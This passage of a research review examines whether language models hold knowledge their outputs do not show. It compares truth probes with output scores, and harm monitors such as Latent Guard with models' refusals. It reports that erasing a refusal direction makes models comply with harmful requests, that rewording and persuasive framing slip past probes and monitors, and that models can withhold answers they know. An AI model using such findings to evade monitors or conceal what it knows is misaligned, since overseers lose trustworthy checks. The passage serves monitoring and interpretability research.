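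The probe had the highest average $K$ for all three models and all four kinds of question. It exceeded the best external method by 40% on average, by 57% for Gemma and by only 14% for Llama. These are relative figures, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The best external method was always P(True), and the gap was small for Llama because P(True) worked well on that model. Llama's gap would have been considerably larger if the probe had been compared with the probability of generating an answer. The amount of "hidden" knowledge therefore depends on how researchers question the model.

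### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure fell to 7.2% when counting only those questions where no other correct wording had come up either and the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

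Luck can explain only a few of these cases. The published counts for the marriage questions imply more than 200 different wrong candidates per question on average, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. The probe's ranking can't simply reflect the model's probabilities either, because the model gave the right answers in these cases almost no probability.

The probe's advantage was modest in practice. Choosing the candidate with the highest probe score gave 23.7% correct answers, averaged over the three models, compared with 22.3% for the most probable candidate and 21.2% for the model's default answer. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in $K$, the probe improved on the most probable candidate by only half a percentage point. When the reference answer was always included among the candidates, the probe's average rose to 32.0%. Many of the correct answers the probe could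 recognise were therefore missing from the model's own candidates.

### What the probe had that the output did not

Gekhman and colleagues used all four methods to score the same candidate answers to each question. $K$ compares answers within one question, so a better cut-off can't raise it. The prompts differed, though, because the probe used activations from the prompt for answering and P(True) used a separate prompt for checking answers. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that a prompt asking for reasoning can change how well a probe separates right from wrong answers even when the model's accuracy doesn't fall. But in early experiments, Gekhman and colleagues got similar results when they tried the checking prompt for the probe.

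The probe had labelled examples, while P(True) had none. The probe learned from 2,000 training questions of the same four kinds, each with one right and one wrong answer, and a further labelled set determined which layer it used. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that the training questions did not give away facts from the test, but a probe could still learn what a typical correct answer looks like.

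The probe might have favoured answers that looked like database entries. In its training data, every right answer was the model's default answer and matched the reference database word for word, while the wrong answers were sampled at a temperature of 2, a high setting that can produce odd wording. In the test, the added reference answers came from the same database, and the wrong candidates were the model's own samples. A text-only baseline would test whether wording influenced the probe, but the study doesn't report one.

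It also does not report results for an external method that uses labels, such as P(True) with worked examples or after fine-tuning. The definition requires the probe to beat every external method, but the experiment compared it with only three.

### Probes that do worse than a prompt

Training a probe on labels doesn't guarantee that it will outperform prompting. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were true, some false, and some neither because they described invented things ("The city of Staakess is located in Marbate"). In some settings, common probes did worse than zero-shot prompting (asking the model without giving it examples).

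The probes that performed worse had been trained only to separate true from false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad adapted them by counting a statement as "neither" if the probe did not assign it exactly one of those labels. But the probes often confidently labeled statements about invented things as true or false. The prompt, by contrast, was a multiple-choice question. Prompting also had a weakness, since models tended to choose one answer too often, as Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct did with "false".

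Probes trained on labelled examples of all three classes did much better, so the result on the same statements depended heavily on the probe's training labels. Even their success is hard to interpret, because a probe may be able to distinguish an invented name like "Staakess" by its spelling, regardless of what the model has stored about cities.

### How much is already in the output?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that a real model, Qwen3-0.6B, behaved like the one in the invented example. They gave it premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The model answered "YES" to all of them, so it was right half the time, but a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964.

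Villuri and colleagues then measured the model's margin, which is its score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" just before it answers. Without any training, the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. But the margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered "YES".

To correct this, they fitted a single number, the cut-off, on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The model's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, closing 31 of the 40 points between it and the probe, which scored 89.8%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid. Showing the model four worked examples gave 81.4% accuracy, mainly by moving the margins back towards zero.

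The larger models had less of a gap to close:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to "YES" or "NO" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's free answers were less accurate mainly because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO". A researcher who compared only the free answers with a probe would have mistaken what was largely a formatting problem for hidden knowledge.

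Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. The differences in AUROC between probe and margin (0.076 for the smallest model, 0.010 and 0.008 for the others) support this, but they shrink in the larger models partly because both AUROCs approach the maximum of 1. In the 8B model, the margin puts about 2.0% of valid-invalid pairs in the wrong order and the probe about 1.1%, so the probe removes close to half of the margin's errors. That estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the AUROC difference runs from almost zero to 0.019. The probe also used labels that the margin did not, so these differences may overstate how much knowledge is hidden.

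A badly chosen output score can make the gap between what a model knows and what it says look much larger. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a direction in a model's activations that points from wrong answers to right ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, choosing answers with this direction was right 80.4% of the time on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Choosing the option with the highest average token probability was right only 28.7% of the time.

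That baseline is a form of cloze scoring. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) explains that cloze scoring adds each option to the question separately, so the model's input never includes the alternatives. Lettered scoring lists all the options and takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Armstrong and colleagues added lettered scoring and tested 12 models in a later version of their paper, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The direction still beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons, but the best lettered result was generally higher than the direction's, except on TruthfulQA.

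On TruthfulQA, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of labelled examples. In the first version of the paper, a direction learned from school science questions beat cloze scoring by 5 to 13 points in three small models, while one learned from TruthfulQA's own questions beat it by 38 to 45 points. The TruthfulQA labels may have helped the researchers find knowledge the models already had, or taught the classifier what a correct TruthfulQA answer looks like.

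Software can also get the output score wrong. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined the default version of P(True) in the lm-polygraph library, which records the probability of the word "True" at a point where the models nearly always write something else. For Qwen3-4B, the resulting score had an AUROC of 0.423 on exam questions and 0.185 on trivia, both below chance, so almost any probe would beat it. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing the two letters their prompt asked for.

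### Giving both sides the labels

A fairer test is to train a classifier on everything available outside the activations, and then see whether adding the activations improves it. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their baseline combined the prompt, the text of the answer, the model's output probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. It had the same labels and the same division into training and test data as the classifier with activations. They measured the gain as

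$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline} + \text{activations}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$$

When the models had to recall identifiers for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, the gain was 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. Qwen had little room for a larger gain because the identifier alone already predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.983. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052) when the baseline also included the full text of its response, so the output-side classifier still missed some predictive information.

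This baseline is stricter than needed to test whether a model knows more than it says, because it also includes clues from the prompt that the model may never have used. Those clues can be strong predictors of whether an answer will be correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), predictions from activations were at most about 3 points better than those from the best classifier based on prompt features, and they were 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure topics.

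Many of these clues show only how hard a question is, so a probe can use them to predict errors without containing any information about the right answer. To rule this out, researchers can compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared answers both across questions and within the same question, at an early stage of a model's reasoning. Once the baseline included question difficulty, activations added little across questions but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. This separation is better evidence for hidden knowledge than a high score across a whole dataset.

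Surface features of an answer can still mislead, even within one question. In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions themselves. For the 4B model, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be detected from the text without examining the model's internals.

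### The part that survives

Villuri and colleagues also designed a task in which the wording of an answer doesn't reveal whether it is true. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true end of another ant's path, and a classifier that saw only the stated position scored exactly 0.500. On short paths, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587, and the probe had 0.704. On longer paths, which the model could not follow, the scores were 0.538 and 0.581. The probe therefore found information missing from the output, but mainly where the model could partly work out the answer.

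Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tested for unreported knowledge without relying on a labelled set of true and false statements. The method presents a model with a question and candidate answers, then identifies which candidate the activations single out. In eight models it found the known answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it reached only 0.28 to 0.40. The score stayed high when a model withheld an answer it knew, and fell when researchers had removed the knowledge by further training. So models can hold knowledge that they don't report, at least when something makes them withhold it, which is a different case from ordinary wrong answers.

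The evidence on ordinary questions supports a weak version of the claim, that activations often contain some information about the right answer that the output scores lack. In the experiments with the fairest baselines, this information added between almost nothing and about 0.06 to AUROC, or 0.12 on the ant task, where only the probe had labels. Gekhman and colleagues' 40% may include a larger real effect, but nobody knows how much of that figure comes from the labels and the form of the answers.

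The strong claim, that the model has the right answer but outputs a different one, fits only a minority of cases. Qwen3-4B got 82 of the 1,200 logic problems wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of those. But the probe's overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it was also wrong on about 30 problems that the model answered correctly. Liu and colleagues would call much of this heterogeneity, meaning that two imperfect readouts make different mistakes on the same questions.

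## Do models recognise harm separately from deciding to refuse?

Unlike truthfulness studies, which compare two readouts of one property, refusal studies compare whether a request is harmful with whether the model refuses it, two properties that usually go together. If a model recognises harmful requests even when it answers them, a developer could detect that recognition in the activations and block the answer. Researchers can take readouts of both properties from the same prompt, so the inputs are easy to match.

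### Two positions in one prompt

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that one direction in activation space controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers computed it by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The requests were therefore labelled by harm, although the result is known as the refusal direction. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the subtraction can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal.

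*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, found at two positions in the prompt. In a chat model's input, the user's request is followed by a few fixed template tokens that end the user's turn and open the model's. The model has processed the whole request by the request's last token, and it computes the first word of its reply at the template's last token.

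At each position, Zhao and colleagues located the cluster of harmful requests that a model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to:

| Exception | Closer cluster at the request's last token | Closer cluster at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | harmful and refused | harmless and answered |
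| Harmless but refused | harmless and answered | harmful and refused |

The activations thus seem to group by harm at the first position and by refusal at the second. Zhao and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. However, a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence here, as it was for truth probes.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another reading of the second column. The model may have misjudged how harmful the exceptions were, in which case the template's last token would also represent harm, but would reflect the model's mistaken judgement. To test this, they added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No".

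Pushing the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction left that answer at "No", and for harmful requests it changed "Certainly" to "No". The change on harmful requests is more informative, because a direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely.

A reader then asked whether "refusal" in this test just meant answering "No". Zhao and colleagues confirmed that it did, and said the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing refusal words. The test is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't show that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

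Zhao and colleagues used the first position to build a monitor called Latent Guard. It compares a request's activations with the average activations for harmful requests, $\mu_\ell^{+}$, and for harmless ones, $\mu_\ell^{-}$, at every layer $\ell$:

$$s(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{\ell}\bigl[\cos(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{+}) - \cos(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{-})\bigr]$$

Latent Guard flags a request if its score is zero or higher. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard on the Qwen2 model has 75% accuracy on harmful prompts with a persuasive framing, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

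### Harm probes on unfamiliar requests

A harm probe can fail before anyone compares it with refusal. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven chat models to distinguish a set of harmless instructions from a set of harmful questions. They then tested the probes on two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. They also asked three of the models directly whether each request was safe. These are the results for probes trained on one of their two harmful sets:

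| Accuracy (%) | Probe, held-out items from its own data | Probe, HarmBench | Probe, AdvBench | Model asked directly, HarmBench | Model asked directly, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.8 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 96.5 | 99.4 |

Probes trained on the other harmful set did better, but none of them flagged more than 43.4% of either collection.

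A transfer failure explains the probe's low accuracy better than a lack of recognition in Qwen2.5-14B, whose answers identified harm far more often than the probe did. Probes trained on HarmBench or AdvBench were at least 98.6% accurate on held-out items from the same collection. The cut-off for flagging a request as harmful may also exaggerate the failure. Both collections contain only harmful requests, so accuracy is just the share that the probe flags. That share falls if all scores are lower on new data, even if the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

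Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned typical phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the requests' harmful content with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes' accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. A text-only baseline that counted words and short word sequences was 84% to 100% accurate on held-out items from its own training sources.

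The harmful examples used to train the probes came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so any phrasing peculiar to either source helped predict the label. Training therefore put little pressure on the probes to learn more than these differences in phrasing.

These results show that a probe with nearly perfect accuracy on its own data can be a bad measure of harm recognition. The models may still recognise harm, and Wang and colleagues conclude from the models' answers to direct questions that the weakness is in the probes. However, adding a question changes the input, and may prompt a judgment that the model wouldn't make if it received only the request.

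### Why harm labels can't separate judgment from decision

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 readouts on 15 open chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They took half of the readouts at the request's last token and half at the template's. They treat any harm score for a model $m$ as a mixture:

$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

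Here $J_m$ is a judgment of how harmful request $x$ is, $P_m$ is the model's tendency to refuse it, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. If the weight $b_m$ is large, the score is a poor independent check, because anything that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the score.

Harm labels can't be used to separate the two weights when harm and refusal coincide. On ordinary held-out requests, the median model refused 94% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. A score of 1 for every refusal and 0 for every answer would then detect harm with an AUROC of (0.94 + 0.99)/2, or about 0.97, even though it depends only on whether the model refused.

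Zhao and colleagues used the exceptions for this reason, but the harmful requests that a model answers tend to look less harmful to any reader. Mishra and colleagues trained a word-frequency classifier on the 200 prompts they had used for Latent Guard. Among harmful requests, it ranked those a model had refused above those it had answered with an AUROC of 0.62, although the classifier had no access to the model. Latent Guard's AUROC was 0.71 at the request's last token, so most of its apparent link with refusal could come from the wording.

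### Prompts on which two models disagree

A more controlled comparison uses only the prompts that one model refuses and another answers. For models A and B, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's harm score separates the prompts A refused from the prompts A answered, within this set. Let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B's score and B's refusals. Mishra and colleagues define the symmetric disagreement statistic as

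$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Take four invented prompts. A refuses the first two and B refuses the last two:

| Prompt | Refused by | Shared harm score | A's score with 2 added for its own refusals | B's score with 2 added for its own refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose first that both models have the same harm scores, 4, 2, 3 and 1. A's refused prompts score higher than its answered ones in three of the four pairs (the exception is 2 against 3), so $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.75. B refused the prompts that A answered and answered the ones A refused, so every comparison is reversed and $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.25. The statistic is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. It is zero whenever the two models share the same scores, however well those scores match one model's refusals.

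Now suppose each model's score also rises by 2 when that model refuses. A's score ranks the two prompts A refuses highest, so $\pi_{AB}$ is 1. B's score orders three of four pairs correctly, so $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.75. The statistic rises to 0.75 because each score now also depends on whether its own model refuses.

In practice, even a direct measure of the decision doesn't reach 1. Mishra and colleagues calculated the probability that a reply begins with one of eight typical refusal openings. This score had a $\Pi$ of 0.45 on one test set and 0.49 on another, partly because they labelled refusals using the whole reply. The statistic also can't detect a tendency to refuse that all the models share, because it would cancel just as a shared judgment does.

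### What each position contains

Mishra and colleagues recomputed Latent Guard at both positions. They used one test set of 1,048 prompts from varied sources, chosen so that the models would differ in what they refused, and another of 2,248 reworded requests. They also compared refused with answered prompts that an equal share of the other models had refused:

| Latent Guard | Request's last token | Template's last token |
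|---|---|---|
| $\Pi$, varied prompts | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| $\Pi$, reworded prompts | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| AUROC for the model's own refusals, harmful prompts | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| AUROC for the model's own refusals, harmless prompts | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The last two rows are for the varied prompts. The values of $\Pi$ are medians over the 78 pairs formed by 13 of the 15 models. The other two had refusal labels too unreliable for this test.

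These figures support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion in a much larger group of models. The score mostly follows something the models share at the request's last token, but follows each model's own decision at the template's last token. Both columns use the same prompts and refusal labels, so neither different inputs nor labelling errors can explain the contrast.

The separation is incomplete. The 95% interval for the value of 0.04 runs from 0.02 to 0.06, which excludes zero, and in six models the score at the request's last token was still related to which harmless prompts the model refused. The layer matters as well as the position. At the template's last token, $\Pi$ on the varied prompts was at most 0.01 in the early layers and between 0.23 and 0.26 in the last third, so the link with the decision develops during processing at that position.

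*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* offers some independent support, since Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) also found separate features for harm and refusal in two models.

A score can be independent of the refusal decision without being evidence of deep recognition. A word-frequency classifier has a $\Pi$ of exactly zero, because the score it gives a prompt doesn't depend on which model is under study. The remaining question is whether the activations at the request's last token contain more information about harm than the words alone.

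### What rewording does to the scores

The reworded set contains 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. Some of the harmful ones have superficial changes in wording, some have a persuasive framing and some are in disguise. The harmless ones either have the same kind of disguise or contain alarming words. Mishra and colleagues compared the activation readouts with two kinds of text-only baseline, one based on word frequencies and the other on sentence embeddings from a small separate model:

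| Readout | Training prompts per class | AUROC, ordinary held-out prompts | AUROC, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, request's last token | 100 | at least 0.998 | 0.62 |
| Linear probe, request's last token | 2,000 | at least 0.998 | 0.81 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 2,000 | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 2,000 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 3 | trained separately | 1.00 | 0.81 |

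Every method is nearly perfect on ordinary prompts, so results on those prompts can't show which method is best. On reworded prompts, the published version of Latent Guard does worse than a word-frequency classifier in all 15 models. The comparison is slightly unfair because the classifier was trained on 20 times as many prompts, but training Latent Guard on the same number raised its score only to 0.65.

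The linear probe used the same training prompts and activation position as this larger version of Latent Guard, so much of Latent Guard's weakness comes from its formula. Mishra and colleagues split the gap between them into two steps. Using the difference between the class averages at a single layer, instead of averaging cosines over all layers, raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74, and learning the direction from the labels raised it to 0.81. A researcher who tested only Latent Guard might have concluded that the models no longer distinguished harmful from harmless requests after rewording.

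The activations had only a small overall advantage over the text-only baselines. The linear probe's AUROC was typically 0.015 higher than the same kind of classifier achieved on sentence embeddings, and the difference was clearly positive in only three of the 15 models. But on prompts with a persuasive framing, the probe scored 0.11 higher, and the advantage held in all 15. So the activations contain some information about harm that the sentence embeddings lack or make harder to extract.

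None of these methods came close to using all the evidence of harm in the text. Jev, a commercial classifier that reads the prompt alongside a written definition of harm, had an AUROC of 0.90 without access to the activations of the models under study. The rewording therefore can't have hidden the harm completely.

Rewording a request can also change whether the model recognises the harm in it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, kept the intent of each request fixed and found that less explicit wording lowered both the model's internal harm score and its tendency to refuse. The model may answer such requests because it hasn't recognised the harm, and a monitor based on that recognition will then miss them too.

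### Comparing at equal false alarms

Any monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests of every kind, so Mishra and colleagues first set the thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts. Each readout flagged about 1% of these, the same share that the model refused. At those thresholds, the linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasively framed harmful prompts that the models had answered and 79% of the disguised ones. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, while the median model refused only 4.5% of them. This makes the high rates on harmful prompts weaker evidence of the recognition without refusal that Zhao and colleagues describe.

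For a fairer comparison, they set each threshold so that the readout flagged as many harmless reworded prompts as the model refused. For the median model, that is about 24 of 536. They then counted the harmful prompts that each readout caught:

| Readout | Share of harmful prompts caught | $\Pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 0.32 | not applicable |
| Latent Guard, request's last token | 0.23 | 0.05 |
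| Linear probe, request's last token | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.24 | 0 |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.33 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Latent Guard, template's last token | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Applied at the template's last token, Latent Guard catches a median of 44% of the harmful prompts across models, while the models refuse a median of 32%. Mishra and colleagues subtracted the two rates within each model and found a median gain of 7.4 points. This differs from the 12-point gap between the medians because the two medians come from different models. The gain was clearly positive in 12 models and clearly negative in none.

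Harm detection therefore works better at the position that Zhao and colleagues associate with refusal than at the one they associate with harm. This seems to be because a refusal either happens or doesn't, while the activations just before the reply also reflect near-refusals. Readouts designed to find a refusal direction did about as well as Latent Guard at this position.

Of the 38 readouts, every one with a $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 beat the model's refusals, with median gains of 4 to 10 points. No readout with a $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less had a median gain above 3 points, and no readout had a $\Pi$ between 0.18 and 0.25. At the template's last token, extra harm labels made the linear probe worse. Its median gain was 8.2 points with 100 training prompts per class, but with 2,000 it was 2.5 points below the refusals, and its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12. If the gain came from a better judgment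 of harm, more labels should have helped.

The comparison still depends on which prompts are in the test. For the linear probe at the request's last token, with 2,000 training prompts per class, the median difference from the model's refusals changes with the harmless prompts that set the threshold:

| Harmless prompts used for the threshold | Difference from the model's refusals |
|---|---|
| All reworded harmless prompts | −2.0 points |
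| Disguised ones only | −7.9 points |
| Ones with alarming words only | +47.1 points |

At the threshold used for the last figure, the probe also flags 59% of the disguised harmless prompts, while the models refuse about 4% of them. The last figure therefore doesn't prove that the probe distinguishes real harm from alarming vocabulary much better than the models' refusals do. The probe's training data included many harmless requests that sounded alarming, which may explain part of its success. The sentence-embedding classifiers were trained on the same data and didn't improve nearly as much, so the activations probably helped too.

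The choice of harmful prompts has a similar effect. The models refused 65% of harmful prompts with superficial changes, and most readouts at the request's last token detected fewer than that. The models refused only 5% of those with persuasive framing, and most of the readouts detected more. The pooled result therefore depends partly on the mix of prompt types.

Two studies rank Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 in opposite orders because only one compared them at equal false-alarm rates. Zhao and colleagues reported accuracy at fixed thresholds, where Latent Guard did much better on persuasively framed prompts. Mishra and colleagues found that when Llama Guard 3 flags a plain prompt, it flags the persuasively framed version only 11% of the time, although its ranking of prompts barely changes. After they adjusted the threshold to equalise false alarms, Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful prompts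 than Latent Guard did at the request's last token in every model.

### When an "answer" isn't an answer

Mishra and colleagues used string matching to label refusals. If a reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as an apology, it counted as a refusal, and otherwise it counted as an answer. Latent Guard's gain at the template's last token depends on these labels. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the share of harmful prompts that the model refused, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_{\text{ans}}$ the shares of refused and answered prompts that the monitor flags. The gain is

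$$\Delta = -\hat{\pi}(1 - h_{\text{ref}}) + (1 - \hat{\pi})\,h_{\text{ans}}$$

With the median values, the monitor loses 0.32 × 0.06, or about 2 points, by missing prompts that the model refused. It gains 0.68 × 0.18, or about 12 points, by flagging prompts that the model supposedly answered. The net gain of about 10 points differs from 7.4 because the medians again come from different models. All of the advantage therefore comes from harmful prompts labelled "answered".

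Most of those labels are misleading. Another language model checked a sample of 135 harmful prompts that three models had supposedly answered, and only 13 of the replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or harmless answers, or refusals in words that weren't on the list. The opposite error was less common, but 28 of 129 supposed refusals weren't real ones. Twenty-two of those followed a persuasive framing, where a model often apologised and then gave some help.

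The gain is small enough for such labelling errors to matter. If about 11% of the replies labelled as answers to harmful prompts were actually refusals, the models' refusal rate would rise by 7.4 points and the typical gain would disappear, assuming that the labels for harmless prompts were correct. However, the sample wasn't limited to replies that Latent Guard flagged. When Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 flagged replies, two were refusals, about half were hedged or harmless versions, and three or four were full answers. Latent Guard does catch some real failures, but it's impossible to tell how many from these labels.

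The same problem affects the original evidence for separate representations, which depends on harmful requests that the model "accepted". For their analysis at the request's last token, Zhao and colleagues labelled replies generated without the template tokens. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that leaving out the tokens mostly made replies incoherent. For Llama-3-8B, the number of "accepted" harmful requests rose from 39 to 226, but the number with real compliance fell from about 34 (88%) to about 23 (10%).

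A harmful request that gets a nonsense reply would look like evidence of recognition without refusal, because it would still be close to other harmful requests at its last token. But the model hasn't recognised the harm and decided to help anyway. Mishra and colleagues used the complete template for their own test at that position, so their support for the separation doesn't depend on these labels.

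Labels based on harm instead of refusal phrases can also be wrong about refusal. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a judge labelled replies "non-harmful" whenever they contained no harmful help. In an audit of 200 such replies in Chinese and Hindi from four smaller models, only 40.0% were genuine refusals, and 51.5% were unusable text or language-related deflections. How often a label is wrong can therefore depend on the inputs, and a change in language or wording may create an apparent gap between recognising harm and refusing without changing either.

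### When fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse less, so it can test this question without rewording the requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained harm probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The probe readings and the models' answers came from the same requests. Two language models judged whether each answer complied, which avoided the problems of string matching. They agreed 98.7% of the time for the main type of fine-tuning.

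AUROC was close to 1 at both positions, which left little room to detect a change. Cao, Lyu and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the scores of harmful and harmless requests were:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests} - \text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

They divided the value for each fine-tuned model by the value for its original, so 1 means no change. Fine-tuning had raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points in 84 of the 138 models:

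| Median share of the original separation | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| 84 models whose refusals weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| 54 models whose refusals did not | 1.01 | 0.87 |

A model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests kept the full separation between harmful and harmless requests in its activations at the request's last token. At the template's last token, the separation fell as compliance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.87. The readout, the requests and the labelling method stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that activations can still distinguish the two kinds of request when a model refuses less often.

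Some of the change at the template's last token is a general effect of fine-tuning. A control probe for whether a request was long or short also lost separation there, keeping 58% of it in the models whose refusals had weakened and 72% in the others. The harm probe's separation followed refusal much more closely. The harm probe still ranked requests well, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, but at its original cut-off it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. A researcher who reported only the results at that cut-off could have concluded that the models had largely lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

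The distinction that survives fine-tuning at the request's last token may still be simpler than a judgment of harm. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and were plainly worded, and under those conditions Wang and colleagues' probes learned typical phrasing. A text-only classifier would keep 100% of its separation after any fine-tuning, because the text doesn't change. Cao, Lyu and colleagues found the same contrast between positions on requests of matched length and on requests from unseen sources, although the probe was weaker to begin with on the unseen sources. Their results make a quirk of one dataset a less likely explanation, but don't show how well the distinction would hold up on the reworded requests on which Latent Guard did so badly.

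## What must a study do to tell the two explanations apart?

Psychologists have faced the same problem for decades. Questionnaires and reaction-time tests of the same attitude often disagree, and researchers dispute whether people hold two attitudes or the tests just differ. Studies of language models can borrow two tools from psychology, a table of correlations introduced in 1959 and a set of experiments from 2008 on attitude tests.

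### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both the trait and the method, meaning everything about the test that is unrelated to the trait. To separate these influences, researchers need at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and the correlations between all the scores.

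One of their examples uses data on schoolchildren from 1934. Classmates rated each child's character, and the children also took a word-association test. For two of the traits, the matrix looks like this:

| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
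| Courtesy, word test | **0.13** | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | **0.12** | 0.27 | (0.38) |

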